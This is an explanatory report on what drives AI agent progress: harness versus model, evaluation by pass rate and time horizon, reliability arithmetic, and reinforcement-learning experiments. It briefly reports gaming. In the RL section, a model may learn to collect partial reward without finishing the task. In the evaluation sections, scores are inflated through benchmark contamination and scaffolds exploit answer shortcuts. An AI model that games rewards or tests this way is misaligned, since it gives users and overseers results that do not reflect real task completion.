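# What drives the rapid gains of AI agents, and why outsiders struggle to track them

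## What an AI agent is made of and what can make it better

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal. The model on its own can only take in and produce text. The software around it, which developers call a harness or a scaffold, opens files, runs programs and searches the web at the model's request, then returns the results. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are the best-known kind. A programmer describes a fault, and the agent looks for the cause, changes the code and checks whether the change works.

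A chatbot that answers one question with one message is not an agent in this sense. Nor is a script that carries out a fixed list of commands, because it does not change course when results come in. Guo, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design, build their definition on that closed loop. In their notation an agent is a pair,

A = ⟨M, H⟩,

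where M is the model (or several models) and H is the harness. They split the harness into six parts: the observations that reach the model, the management of its input, the control loop, the actions open to it, the store of files and progress, and a layer for checks and permissions.

Agents have improved quickly, and the pairing of M and H is one reason the improvement is hard to explain. A company that releases a new agent has often changed both at once, and it usually publishes only part of what it did to either.

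### One bug fix, step by step

Suppose a web application should keep people logged in for an hour but logs them out after a minute. One part of the program stores the session length in minutes, as 60, and another part reads that number as seconds. One of the project's automatic tests fails because of this bug. A programmer describes the problem in a sentence and asks an agent to fix it.

The scaffold starts by building the model's input. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1*, a newsletter issue on the state of agents, describes this input as a stack of layers: general rules, project rules, the user's instructions, the conversation so far and earlier tool results. Many scaffolds add a list of the available tools and facts about the machine, such as the current folder.

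The model then chooses its next action by generating text, which is either a final answer or a request to use a tool, such as searching the code for the word "session". If its rules permit the command, the scaffold runs it, appends the output to the input and calls the model again on the longer text. One such pass is called a step.

The model first requests the file that sets the session length and then a run of the tests, which confirms the failure. Its first edit converts minutes to seconds everywhere the program reads the number. When the scaffold runs the tests again, the logout test passes but a different one fails, because the "remember me" feature already did its own conversion. With that failure in its input, the model generates a narrower edit, and all the tests pass. The model then produces a closing message instead of another tool request, which ends the loop. ByteByteGo's *How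 OpenAI Codex Works* describes a similar sequence of reading, testing, editing and retesting when a user asks Codex to repair a login module. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* calls the loop the core logic of Codex CLI, the version of OpenAI's agent that runs in a terminal.

The run could also have failed. Scaffolds commonly limit the number of steps, and an evaluator may limit time or money as well. An agent that keeps trying variants of the wrong edit will reach one of these limits with the test still failing.

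Long tasks are harder for an agent because each step adds text, and a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. The Decoder reports that when a scaffold doesn't manage this limit, the agent loses early decisions, contradicts itself or abandons the work midway. A common remedy is to replace older steps with a summary, which saves room but may drop a detail that matters later. Some of these remedies have little theory behind them. According to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026), OpenAI arrived at several of its own after users reported bugs.

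### Four places where improvement can enter

The same bug fix could go better for four different reasons, and two of them involve a change to the model itself.

Pre-training is the first and broadest stage of training. Developers run the model over an enormous amount of text and other data, and adjust its parameters (the numbers that determine its output) so that it predicts the data better. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The result is a base model. In the example, better pre-training would probably give the model wider knowledge. A model whose training data included more code is more likely to diagnose the problem correctly from a few lines in which minutes and seconds do not match.

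Post-training covers all training after that, and it also changes the parameters. Developers may train the model further on worked examples. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training adjusts it towards the attempts that earn a reward. This method suits code repair well because tests check the result automatically. The passing test that ended the loop could also have supplied the reward. Guo and colleagues report that developers increasingly train whole patterns of agent behaviour into the parameters this way, including planning, tool use and recovery from errors. A model trained this way might request the tests before its first edit without being told to.

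Planning and reasoning effort affect an agent while it works, without changing the model's parameters. Reasoning effort is how much text a model may generate to work out an answer or action before giving it. With more reasoning effort, the model in the example might find every place that reads the session length before editing anything, and so avoid breaking the "remember me" feature. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the effect with a model named s1, whose results on competition mathematics and PhD-level science questions rose substantially when it could use more computation per answer. Those are question-and-answer tests, though, and a bug fix can go wrong in other ways.

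The scaffold is the remaining part of the agent to improve, and changing it also leaves the model's parameters as they are. A better search tool might find the faulty file in one step instead of five. Trimming a long test log leaves more of the context window for code. A rule that blocks the agent's final message while any test still fails would keep it from finishing after its first, flawed edit.

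The boundaries between these are less firm than the list suggests, because the same skill can be built into the scaffold or trained into the model. An engineer can write a scaffold that runs the tests after every edit, or a developer can train the model to request them unprompted. *Prompting, Scaffolding, Post-Training*, loafengr's newsletter essay on how these methods developed, describes a steady shift from scaffolding to training. In its account, researchers first used well-chosen instructions to get more reasoning out of fixed models, then wrote software to direct the extra computation, and then trained models to direct more of it themselves. Models still need a scaffold because they cannot execute their own commands.

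### How evaluators score an agent

The simplest score is the pass rate, the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent completes. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of checking them. SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, uses tests to check whether agents have fixed real problems from public software projects. Success depends on the state the agent leaves behind. In an example from Anthropic's guidance on evaluating agents, a flight-booking agent that ends by announcing a booking has succeeded only if the reservation exists in the database.

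Pass rates depend on how hard the chosen tasks happen to be, so 60% on one benchmark and 60% on another may have little in common. The time horizon puts agents on a scale of task length. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, records or estimates how long skilled people need for each task, and then fits a curve on which the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵏ)

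Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, k sets how steeply success falls, and h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. The 80% time horizon, where the curve passes through 0.8, is always shorter. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues gave just over two hours at 50% and about 25 minutes at 80% for the most capable systems on software tasks. Newer agents have gone well beyond both. These values imply a k of a little over 0.8, which puts the 90% time horizon at only nine or ten minutes. An agent with a two-hour horizon is therefore far from reliable enough to leave alone for two hours. The tasks are also tidier than ordinary work, with fewer missing instructions and competing demands.

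Both scores measure the model and the scaffold together. Whether the logout test passes depends as much on what the scaffold showed the model, allowed it to run and cut off as on what the model generated. Anthropic's engineers say that evaluating an agent means evaluating the two working together, and Guo and colleagues treat performance as a property of the pairing. Changing the scaffold alone can raise a score substantially. The Chinese model GLM-5.1, with its parameters unchanged, went from 52.5% to 65.5% on 100 SWE-bench Verified tasks after changes to its tools, context and feedback, according to PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026), a Korean summary of the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report.

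A gain alone therefore doesn't show what caused it. If an agent's pass rate rises from 50% to 60% between two releases, the cause could be better pre-training, more reinforcement learning, a larger allowance for reasoning, a new search tool, or two of these that help only in combination. The test itself may also be the cause. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*, a post on a software vendor's blog, describes a newer model that appeared to beat an older one at writing database queries. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the surrounding software. When an Anthropic engineer fixed the defect, much of the improvement disappeared. Bengio and colleagues add that many models may have seen benchmark questions during training, which would raise their scores without any gain in skill.

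People inside the companies have this problem too. In *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, Mullen and Gunderman (2026), engineers at Google, write that developers new to the work often see an overall benchmark score move by a few points and have no idea why. Unlike outsiders, these developers can see every component.

To find out what a model can do, an evaluator has to look for the instructions, tools and reasoning effort that bring out its best performance, a process researchers call elicitation. A low score may mean only that nobody did enough of it. Bengio and colleagues note that results also depend heavily on the wording of the input and the choice of test examples, which makes it difficult to prove that a system cannot do something.

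### Open-weight, closed and unreleased models

How closely outsiders can study an agent's parts depends on how its developer released the model. Anyone can download and run the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, so a researcher can try different scaffolds with the same weights, or keep the scaffold and train the model further. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, if at all. They can often connect their own scaffold to that service, but they cannot examine the weights, and they depend on the developer to tell them when the model behind the service has changed.

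A company can publish a model's weights and disclose very little about how it trained the model. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term "open source" for models whose developers also release such things as training data, code and documentation, though they note that people still disagree about exactly which of these the term requires.

An agent's scaffold (H) may be public even when its model (M) is not. OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex CLI but keeps its leading models closed, and the program can run other companies' models through a common interface, as InfoQ notes. Outsiders can read the code of H in such an agent, but they can study M only through its output.

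Some models never reach outsiders. Bengio and colleagues distinguish external deployment, in which customers or the public use a system, from internal deployment, in which only the developer's staff do. In July 2025, for example, an unreleased experimental model from OpenAI solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level. Independent testers can evaluate only the models they can access, so the best score on a public leaderboard is a lower limit on what AI companies' best models can do, and the size of the gap is generally unknown.

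### The usual explanation of recent gains

The *International AI Safety Report* gives the closest thing to a standard account of why agents have improved. More than 100 experts, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations, guided its second edition, published in February 2026. Governments asked for the series at a summit in 2023, and its main audience is policymakers.

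Bengio and colleagues write that advances over the past decade came largely from bigger training runs. They say that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models use more computing power while they work on a problem, although larger pre-training runs still help. They point to GPT-5, which outperformed GPT-4.5 on a range of benchmarks although OpenAI had likely used less computing power to train it. For agents in particular, they credit better ways of combining models with tools. With memory, a web browser, control of a computer and the scaffolding to connect them, a model can plan, remember important details and pursue a goal with much less human help. They cite an estimate that the length of software tasks agents can complete was doubling about every seven months.

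This account covers all four places of improvement but does not estimate how much each contributed to the gains. When Bengio and colleagues turn to forecasting, they name computing power, better algorithms and data as the drivers of progress at the frontier, but not scaffolds. They estimate that training compute grows about 5 times a year, algorithmic efficiency 2 to 6 times and the size of training datasets 2.5 times. The GPT-5 comparison is suggestive, but it rests on an estimate of how much computing power each model took, and it does not separate the effect of post-training from the effects of reasoning effort or more efficient pre-training.

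Bengio and colleagues attribute the vagueness partly to a lack of public information about how companies build these systems, which they call the main gap in the evidence. The gap is widest for systems that companies use only internally. They accept that some secrecy is necessary to protect trade secrets and intellectual property.

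## Theory of how better models and better scaffolds combine

Bengio and colleagues name several sources of recent gains but do not say how much each contributed. Simple arithmetic about reliability shows why agents can improve so quickly and why each source's contribution is hard to separate.

Suppose a task takes n steps, an agent gets each step right with probability p, and a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is then pⁿ. Setting pⁿ to one half and solving for n gives the 50% length, the number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time:

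n₅₀ = ln 0.5 / ln p

The 50% length is about 34 steps at p = 0.98, 69 at 0.99 and 138 at 0.995. When p is close to 1, ln p is close to −(1 − p), so the 50% length is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, and halving the error rate roughly doubles the length.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to explain how progress can seem to slow on tests of short tasks while METR's time horizon keeps doubling. Raising per-step accuracy from 0.98 to 0.99 roughly doubles the length of task a model can complete. The next doubling takes half a percentage point, and the one after that a quarter. Someone who tested only single steps would see smaller and smaller gains while task length grew exponentially.

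The formula also implies that the task length at which an agent succeeds 50% of the time is about 3.1 times the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time, whatever the value of p. In the time horizons that Bengio and colleagues reported, the ratio is about five, so real success falls more gradually with length than pⁿ does. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, so p is higher for some tasks in a benchmark than for others.

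### Adding a scaffold that repairs errors

Now suppose a scaffold catches and repairs a share c of the model's mistakes, for example by running a project's tests after every edit. The error left per step falls from (1 − p) to (1 − p)(1 − c), and the 50% length becomes roughly

n₅₀ ≈ 0.69 / ((1 − p)(1 − c))

The two factors multiply. The table compares an older model (p = 0.98) with a newer one that makes half as many errors (p = 0.99), each with and without a scaffold that catches half of the errors (c = 0.5).

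| Agent | Error left per step | 50% length | Pass rate on 20-step tasks | Pass rate on 300-step tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model alone | 2% | 34 steps | 67% | 0.2% |
| Newer model alone | 1% | 69 steps | 82% | 5% |
| Older model with scaffold | 1% | 69 steps | 82% | 5% |
| Newer model with scaffold | 0.5% | 138 steps | 90% | 22% |

Each change doubles the length, and together they quadruple it. The scaffold adds 35 steps to the older model and 69 to the newer one, so its contribution in steps depends on whether it comes before or after the model upgrade.

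Pass rates are even more misleading, because the same underlying effect produces opposite patterns at different task lengths. On 20-step tasks, the scaffold adds 15 percentage points to the older model's pass rate and only 9 to the newer one's, so an evaluator might conclude that better models need scaffolds less. On 300-step tasks, it adds 5 points for the older model and 17 for the newer one, which suggests the opposite.

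### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation assumes that steps are independent and equally hard, that the scaffold can repair mistakes, and that it catches the same share of them with any model.

The least reliable necessary step limits how often an agent can complete a task. If the model gets that step right 10% of the time, a single attempt at the task succeeds at most 10% of the time, however reliable the other steps are. A scaffold can help by retrying. Ten independent attempts at the step give a 65% chance of at least one success, provided the scaffold can recognise the right answer. If the model never gets the step right, retrying is useless, and either the model has to acquire the ability or the scaffold has to supply a tool that does the step. On such tasks, a new model can take an agent from certain failure to frequent success, which multiplying earlier gains would not predict.

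Steps are not independent either. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number attached to each, named one word per turn, and asked for the running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best performer in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then altered the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. The more errors it contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100, and this affected larger models too. The task is artificial, but because the researchers planted the errors, the result is good evidence that one mistake makes the next more likely.

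Observations of longer runs mostly agree. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that average accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. The results in *Beyond pass@1* (2026) are more mixed. One of its ten models, Qwen3 30B, passed 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, below the 33% expected if errors were independent. Yet the average across all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5% over the same range, staying above the expected figure of about 34%. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline but not a confirmed law. It suggests that runs may instead either go well or go badly wrong, for reasons researchers cannot yet predict.

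Repair also takes time, and a run can fail before it is repaired. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. In its example, at each step a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, while a contaminated run recovers with probability r or fails irreversibly with probability 0.05. Increasing r from 0 to 0.25 raises the chance of getting through 100 steps without failing irreversibly from about 0.1 to about 0.6.

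The simpler formula gives almost the same answer. A contaminated run eventually recovers with probability r / (r + 0.05), or 0.83 when r is 0.25, and this probability serves as c. The error left per step is then 0.03 × 0.17, or about 0.005, and 0.995¹⁰⁰ is about 0.6. So c depends on how quickly mistakes are repaired compared with how quickly they do damage. For example, a check that finds a mistake after twenty steps helps little if the agent sends a wrong payment after five.

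Wang and colleagues also examined 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but none of the responses removed the error. Anthropic's Claude annotated the runs, and the sample left out successful runs, where repairs may have worked, so these figures cannot be used to estimate c. They do suggest that better checks could rescue runs without a more capable model.

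The share c may also fall as models improve. Wang and colleagues cite a test in which agents flagged 91% of explicit tool errors but only 59% of wrong values that looked plausible. Suppose half of the older model's 2% error rate comes from obvious mistakes, and the scaffold catches exactly those, leaving 1%. If the newer model stops making the obvious mistakes, it also has a 1% error rate, and the scaffold has nothing to catch. The newer model's 50% length with the scaffold is then 69 steps, not the 138 it would be if the scaffold still caught half of its errors. How far the gains multiply therefore depends on whether the model and the scaffold remove different errors.

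### The agent as a control loop

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, put more weight on the scaffold. They borrow from control engineering, in which a controller measures a system and corrects it, as a thermostat regulates a heating system. In their account, the scaffold is the controller and the model is the system it governs.

Let sₜ be the agent's state at step t, which consists of its context window and its stored memory. The model generates its next action from only the part of sₜ that the scaffold puts into its input, and it keeps no memory between steps except what the scaffold puts back. In the login bug, if the scaffold cut the test log just above the line about the "remember me" feature, the model would choose its next edit without the most useful fact in the log.

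Zhang and colleagues define three properties of this loop. An agent is stable if its expected distance from the goal does not grow from one step to the next. An agent whose every repair breaks something else, for example, is unstable. Context drift is the rate at which task-relevant information drops out of the context window. Control lag is the number of steps between the scaffold detecting a fault and a correction reaching the model. A longer lag gives an error more time to spread, which lowers the chance of recovery in Wang and colleagues' three-state picture.

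These definitions are not yet a tested theory. Formally, drift measures how far the context window has moved from its starting text. An agent that reads the right files also moves away from that text, so high drift could reflect progress rather than loss. Control lag is counted from when an error is detected, so it leaves out undetected errors. Zhang and colleagues ran three models in three scaffolds, but they did not estimate any of the three properties in those runs, and they have not run the stress test they designed. *Context Assembly as the Controlled Variable* (2026), which also applies control theory to agents, offers no strong formal guarantee either, partly because the model being controlled behaves randomly.

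Zhang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that "no model upgrade compensates for the absence of feedback structure". This is plainly right in the sense that no model can learn from test results if the scaffold never runs the tests. But a better model may need those results less often. In the arithmetic above, a model with p = 0.995 and no error-catching reaches the same 138 steps as one with p = 0.98 and a scaffold that catches three quarters of its mistakes. Zhang and colleagues accept that better models make fewer errors, but they also make the stronger claim that the response to an error depends on the scaffold and does not improve with the model.

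The running-total experiment is evidence against that. When Sinha and colleagues tested Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering, accuracy at turn 100 stayed steady even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The models did not correct the old totals, but the errors stopped spreading. Removing earlier turns from the input, which a scaffold can do, also reduced the problem in models without this training, so either the model or the scaffold could deal with the same weakness.

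Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) ran a more practical test in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*. They had agents build machine-learning systems for tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark that compares agents with human competitors. Letting the model read files, run code and see errors produced by far the largest improvement in the study, over a baseline in which it wrote a complete program in one reply and saw only the error message if the program crashed. Once the model had direct access, search procedures and teams of agents added no statistically significant gain. One long session with a few simple tools matched or beat four elaborate public scaffolds with every strong model they tried. The single session fell behind on average only with a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, where one of the four scaffolds did better, though the margins of error overlapped.

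The result supports the narrow claim that agents need feedback from their environment. It is evidence against the idea that strong models need a scaffold to decide how to use that feedback, at least on this kind of work. But the confidence intervals were wide, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit from the extra scaffolding.

### What repeated calls can compute

A different argument for scaffolds comes from the theory of computation. In October 2026, Gai, Block and Risteski asked in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* whether a model can learn to do alone what it does when a scaffold calls it many times.

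Their example is checking whether any route leads from one place to another on a map of one-way streets. The model only has to look up whether a street runs directly from one given place to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the places reached so far. It uses the model to find which streets lead out of the newest ones, adds any new places to the list, and repeats until it finds nothing new. If the destination is on the list, a route exists. For a map of N places, this takes at most N² model calls, and the scaffold's memory grows only in proportion to N.

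Answering the whole question in a single pass is much harder. A transformer, the design behind current language models, passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, circuits of fixed depth can reproduce anything such a model computes, and the class of problems these circuits can solve is called TC⁰. Route-finding on one-way streets is among the hardest problems in another class, NL, which contains the problems a machine can solve with very little memory if it may guess and check. Most researchers believe that some problems in NL lie outside TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. If they are right, no transformer of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve every route-finding problem in a single pass.

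Gai and colleagues show that a little written reasoning does not remove the limit that comes from fixed depth. If the length of the reasoning grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, there are few enough possible texts for a circuit to check them all at once, and the combined circuit still has a fixed depth.

The theorem covers all possible maps as they grow without bound, so it doesn't establish how a model of a given size will do on maps of a given size. It also doesn't settle what a model can do with longer reasoning or more layers. Even an agent in a minimal loop makes repeated calls and can keep notes in a file. The theorem therefore supports having some loop and some memory, which Brilliantov and colleagues' simplest agent already has.

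Gai and colleagues tested whether training could make up the difference. They placed a tiny model, with about 680,000 parameters, inside scaffolds that searched for solutions and backed out of dead ends, and trained a second model of the same size on written records of those searches. The tasks were completing sequences of nested brackets and solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes a box to a target. The trained model never matched the scaffolded one, even with twenty times as many records or longer training. In some tests the scaffold used a perfect checker that the trained model lacked, so part of the gap reflects missing information rather than a lack of capacity.

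A test on competition mathematics avoids that problem. The scaffold prompted Qwen3-1.7B, a small public model, to write several independent solutions and then merge them in stages. One call to the model without extra training scored about 31%, while the scaffold reached 43.6% with 85 calls per problem. Training the model to write out the whole procedure in one pass raised its score to roughly 36%, or about two fifths of the way to the scaffold's score.

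The gap narrowed when the trained model was larger or wrote out more of its steps. A trained 4-billion-parameter model overtook the scaffolded 1.7-billion-parameter one on the mathematics problems, though the larger model was probably stronger before training. On an arithmetic task with 20 operations, a small model matched its scaffold once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps. Simpler scaffolds were also easier to learn. All of these results came from training on written examples, and reinforcement learning might do better.

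### Whether training absorbs the scaffold's gains

Two predictions follow from these arguments. If training absorbs scaffold gains, developers will teach models the checks and habits that scaffolds now impose, and the same scaffold will add less to each new generation. If the gains persist, scaffolds will keep supplying something the weights cannot hold, such as memory outside the model or fresh results from the environment. In the formula, a scaffold multiplies the 50% length by 1 / (1 − c), which is two for a scaffold that catches half the errors. This factor will stay roughly constant from one model to the next if the gains persist, and shrink towards one if training absorbs them.

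*Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that a model can learn through training what a scaffold would otherwise provide. The researchers developed specialised scaffolds for spreadsheet work, tasks across several applications, and chemistry problems. A reviewing agent used the guidance in those scaffolds to correct a model's responses before they took effect, and the researchers trained the 9-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-9B on the corrected runs. Without the specialised scaffolds, its average success rate rose from 23.3% to 44.3%, compared with 41.7% for the untrained model with them. *Training with Harnesses* (2026) reports something similar for reasoning tasks. On a legal benchmark, reattaching the scaffold after training interfered with what the model had learnt.

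The two studies tested different conditions, which may explain why these results seem to contradict those of Gai and colleagues. Ye and colleagues left their model in a minimal loop where it could run commands, see the results and act again. The model had to absorb know-how, but the loop still provided feedback and repeated calls. Gai and colleagues removed the loop and made the model produce everything in one pass. Together, the studies suggest that training can replace a scaffold's instructions and habits much more readily than it can replace the loop.

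Ye and colleagues also tried the specialised scaffolds on stronger models without any training, and the gains varied by task. With a scaffold, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 83% to 84% on spreadsheet tasks and from 50% to 66% on chemistry problems, but fell from 96.4% to 94.6% on the application tasks, a difference of one scenario out of 56. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained 16 points on the application tasks and 25 on chemistry. These results fit absorption where the stronger model already does well alone. However, a score near 100% leaves little room for gain, so we cannot tell from GPT-5.6 Sol's application result whether the scaffold has become redundant.

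Some apparent scaffold gains will not carry over to new tasks. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) examined software that searches automatically for better scaffolds. In 14 of the 21 settings with significant gains on the search tasks, more than half of the gain came from overfitting to those tasks or from using more computing power on each attempt. In one question set, the same answer option was correct in all 21 questions where it appeared, a shortcut that a scaffold could exploit. Such a gain may disappear with the next model or question set, and its disappearance would not tell us much about absorption in either case.

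Both predictions could also hold. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) argues that stronger models take over the simpler parts of a scaffold while making more ambitious scaffolds possible. Detailed instructions written to cover a model's weaknesses become unnecessary, and engineers move on to tasks that were previously too hard. In that case, any particular scaffold would lose its value over time, while the best scaffold available at each date might still add as much as ever. To tell these possibilities apart, a researcher would have to run the same old and new scaffolds on several generations of models, using tasks long enough that even the best pairing often fails.

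## Experiments that change the training

Few researchers outside the large AI companies can afford to pre-train a big model, but someone with a single powerful graphics processor (GPU) can download a small open-weight model and train it further. Most controlled experiments on training are therefore on post-training, and recently most of those have been on reinforcement learning. Researchers can use them to compare the same model before and after one known change, which they can't do with two releases of a commercial agent.

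### How reinforcement learning changes an agent

Reinforcement learning needs an RL environment, which consists of a task, the tools for attempting it and an automatic check of success. For the login bug, the environment would be a copy of the faulty project, commands for reading and editing files, and the project's tests. During training, the model makes several attempts, each in a fresh copy of the project. After each attempt, the tests run, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to make the actions in successful attempts more probable and those in failed attempts less probable. The cycle repeats with the adjusted model.

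Even modest experiments require a model to write a great many answers. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 16 answers to each of 512 problems before every update, or about 1.6 million answers over 200 updates.

The aim is to raise the average reward, written J(θ), where θ stands for the model's parameters. The basic method is the policy gradient ("policy" is the field's word for the probabilities with which a model chooses its actions). It estimates which way to move the parameters:

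∇J(θ) = average over attempts of [ (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ | xₜ) ]

R is the attempt's reward. At step t, xₜ is the model's input, aₜ is the action it chose, and π(aₜ | xₜ) is the probability it gave to that action. Moving the parameters in the direction ∇ log π makes the action more probable. The baseline b is roughly the expected reward on that task, so training makes an attempt's actions more likely if it did better than expected and less likely if it did worse.

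Most of the open experiments use a version called group-relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, which takes the baseline from the attempts themselves. The model attempts the same task G times, and attempt i gets an advantage that replaces (R − b):

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model tries eight times to fix the login bug and the tests pass twice. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure has one of −0.58. Suppose also that the model ran the tests before editing anything in four attempts, including both successes. The advantages of those four attempts add up to 2.31, and those of the other four to −2.31. The update therefore makes running the tests first more probable, even though two of the tests-first attempts failed. In a toy model with one adjustable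 number for this choice and a step size of 1, a single update would raise its probability from 50% to 57%. Real training changes a model much less at a time, and many algorithms cap the change so that one lucky batch can't distort the model.

If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. A model that completes a task half the time will almost always produce a group with both successes and failures. At a 10% success rate, 57% of groups are mixed, and at 1%, only 8% are. This kind of training therefore works mainly on tasks that the model can already complete sometimes.

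### Assigning credit over many steps

A model that solves a maths problem in one reply also makes many choices, but it writes the whole solution itself. An agent's attempt mixes its own actions with tool outputs, may run to hundreds of steps, and is usually checked only at the end. Standard GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same advantage. An attempt that diagnosed the login bug correctly but broke the "remember me" feature with its last edit earns the same 0 as one that never opened the right file. The update then makes the correct diagnosis less probable along with the bad edit.

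Over enough attempts this tends to average out, because good diagnoses turn up more often in successful runs. But the longer the attempt, the more actions share one reward, and the more attempts it takes to tell which actions helped. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran into a simple form of this problem in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, when they trained small models on chess puzzles. A model earned its reward only if it found every move of the solution, so getting four moves right and the fifth wrong earned no more than getting the first move wrong.

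Successes also become rarer as tasks lengthen. At 90% reliability per step, a model completes a 5-step task 59% of the time and a 50-step task 0.5% of the time. At 0.5%, only about 4% of groups of eight attempts would contain a success to learn from. Designers can reward partial progress instead, for example by counting how many tests pass, but then they have to decide in advance what counts as progress, and a model may learn to collect the partial reward without finishing the task. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the environment's responses can be partly random, so a sound action may fail through bad luck and the reward will count against it.

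### Whether training adds ability or only reliability

When an RL-trained model scores higher, it may be solving problems it couldn't solve before, or it may be succeeding more often on problems it could already solve sometimes. Researchers try to separate the two with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability q on each attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in k attempts is 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ.

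An invented example shows why k matters. Before training, a model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 1% of the time. After training, it solves A 80% of the time and never solves B. Its average score on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 40%. With 256 attempts at each problem, however, the untrained model would average 96% and the trained one only 50%.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this pattern across mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The researchers compared models from the Qwen2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 families, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after RL. They trained the visual reasoning model and used trained models released by other groups for mathematics and coding. The trained models did better on one attempt, sometimes by nearly 30 percentage points, but the untrained models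 overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the single-attempt score on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while the score for 256 attempts fell.

Lucky guesses could explain some of the untrained models' late gains on mathematics, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to some of the hardest problems. In one set of school-level questions, the untrained model had solved 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one solution was properly reasoned. They concluded that current RL makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce and does not give it new ways to reason. A 7-billion-parameter model trained instead on reasoning written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 stayed well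 ahead of its untrained version at every k.

These were all tasks that a model answers in one reply. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, tested whether the same holds for an agent with a search tool. They varied the number of attempts, k, and the number of search rounds allowed in each attempt, T. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on 200 questions that each needed facts from two encyclopedia paragraphs, and a second copy to imitate 200 model solutions to the same questions.

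The test had 100 mathematics questions, 100 comparison questions and 100 bridge questions. The agent answered the mathematics questions without any tool. Comparison questions require two searches that can be run independently, while in bridge questions the second search depends on the first. For example, to name the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first find out who the director is. The table gives the results on bridge questions with up to five rounds of searching.

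| Model | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 36% | 54% | 68% | 77% |
| After imitation training | 27% | 49% | 64% | 73% |
| After RL | 34% | 54% | 69% | 81% |

The RL-trained agent scored slightly worse than the starting model on a single attempt but four points better with 64 attempts, the reverse of what Yue and colleagues had found. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expanded what the agent could do. Extra rounds of searching raised scores far more than the training did. With 64 attempts, the starting model scored 3% with no searches, 67% with one round and 76% with two. Both models levelled off after two rounds, so the RL-trained agent had not learned to make longer chains of searches.

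A four-point gain on 100 questions is weak evidence that the RL training helped. The RL-trained agent solved five bridge questions that the starting model never solved, and failed one that it had solved. If the training had made no difference and each of these six changes was equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On the mathematics questions, where the researchers expected no effect, three questions changed in each direction. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a question, because a model that succeeds 1% of the time fails 64 times in a row more often than not. The evidence that RL did better than imitation is stronger, since the RL-trained agent solved nine bridge questions that the imitation-trained agent missed, while the reverse happened only once.

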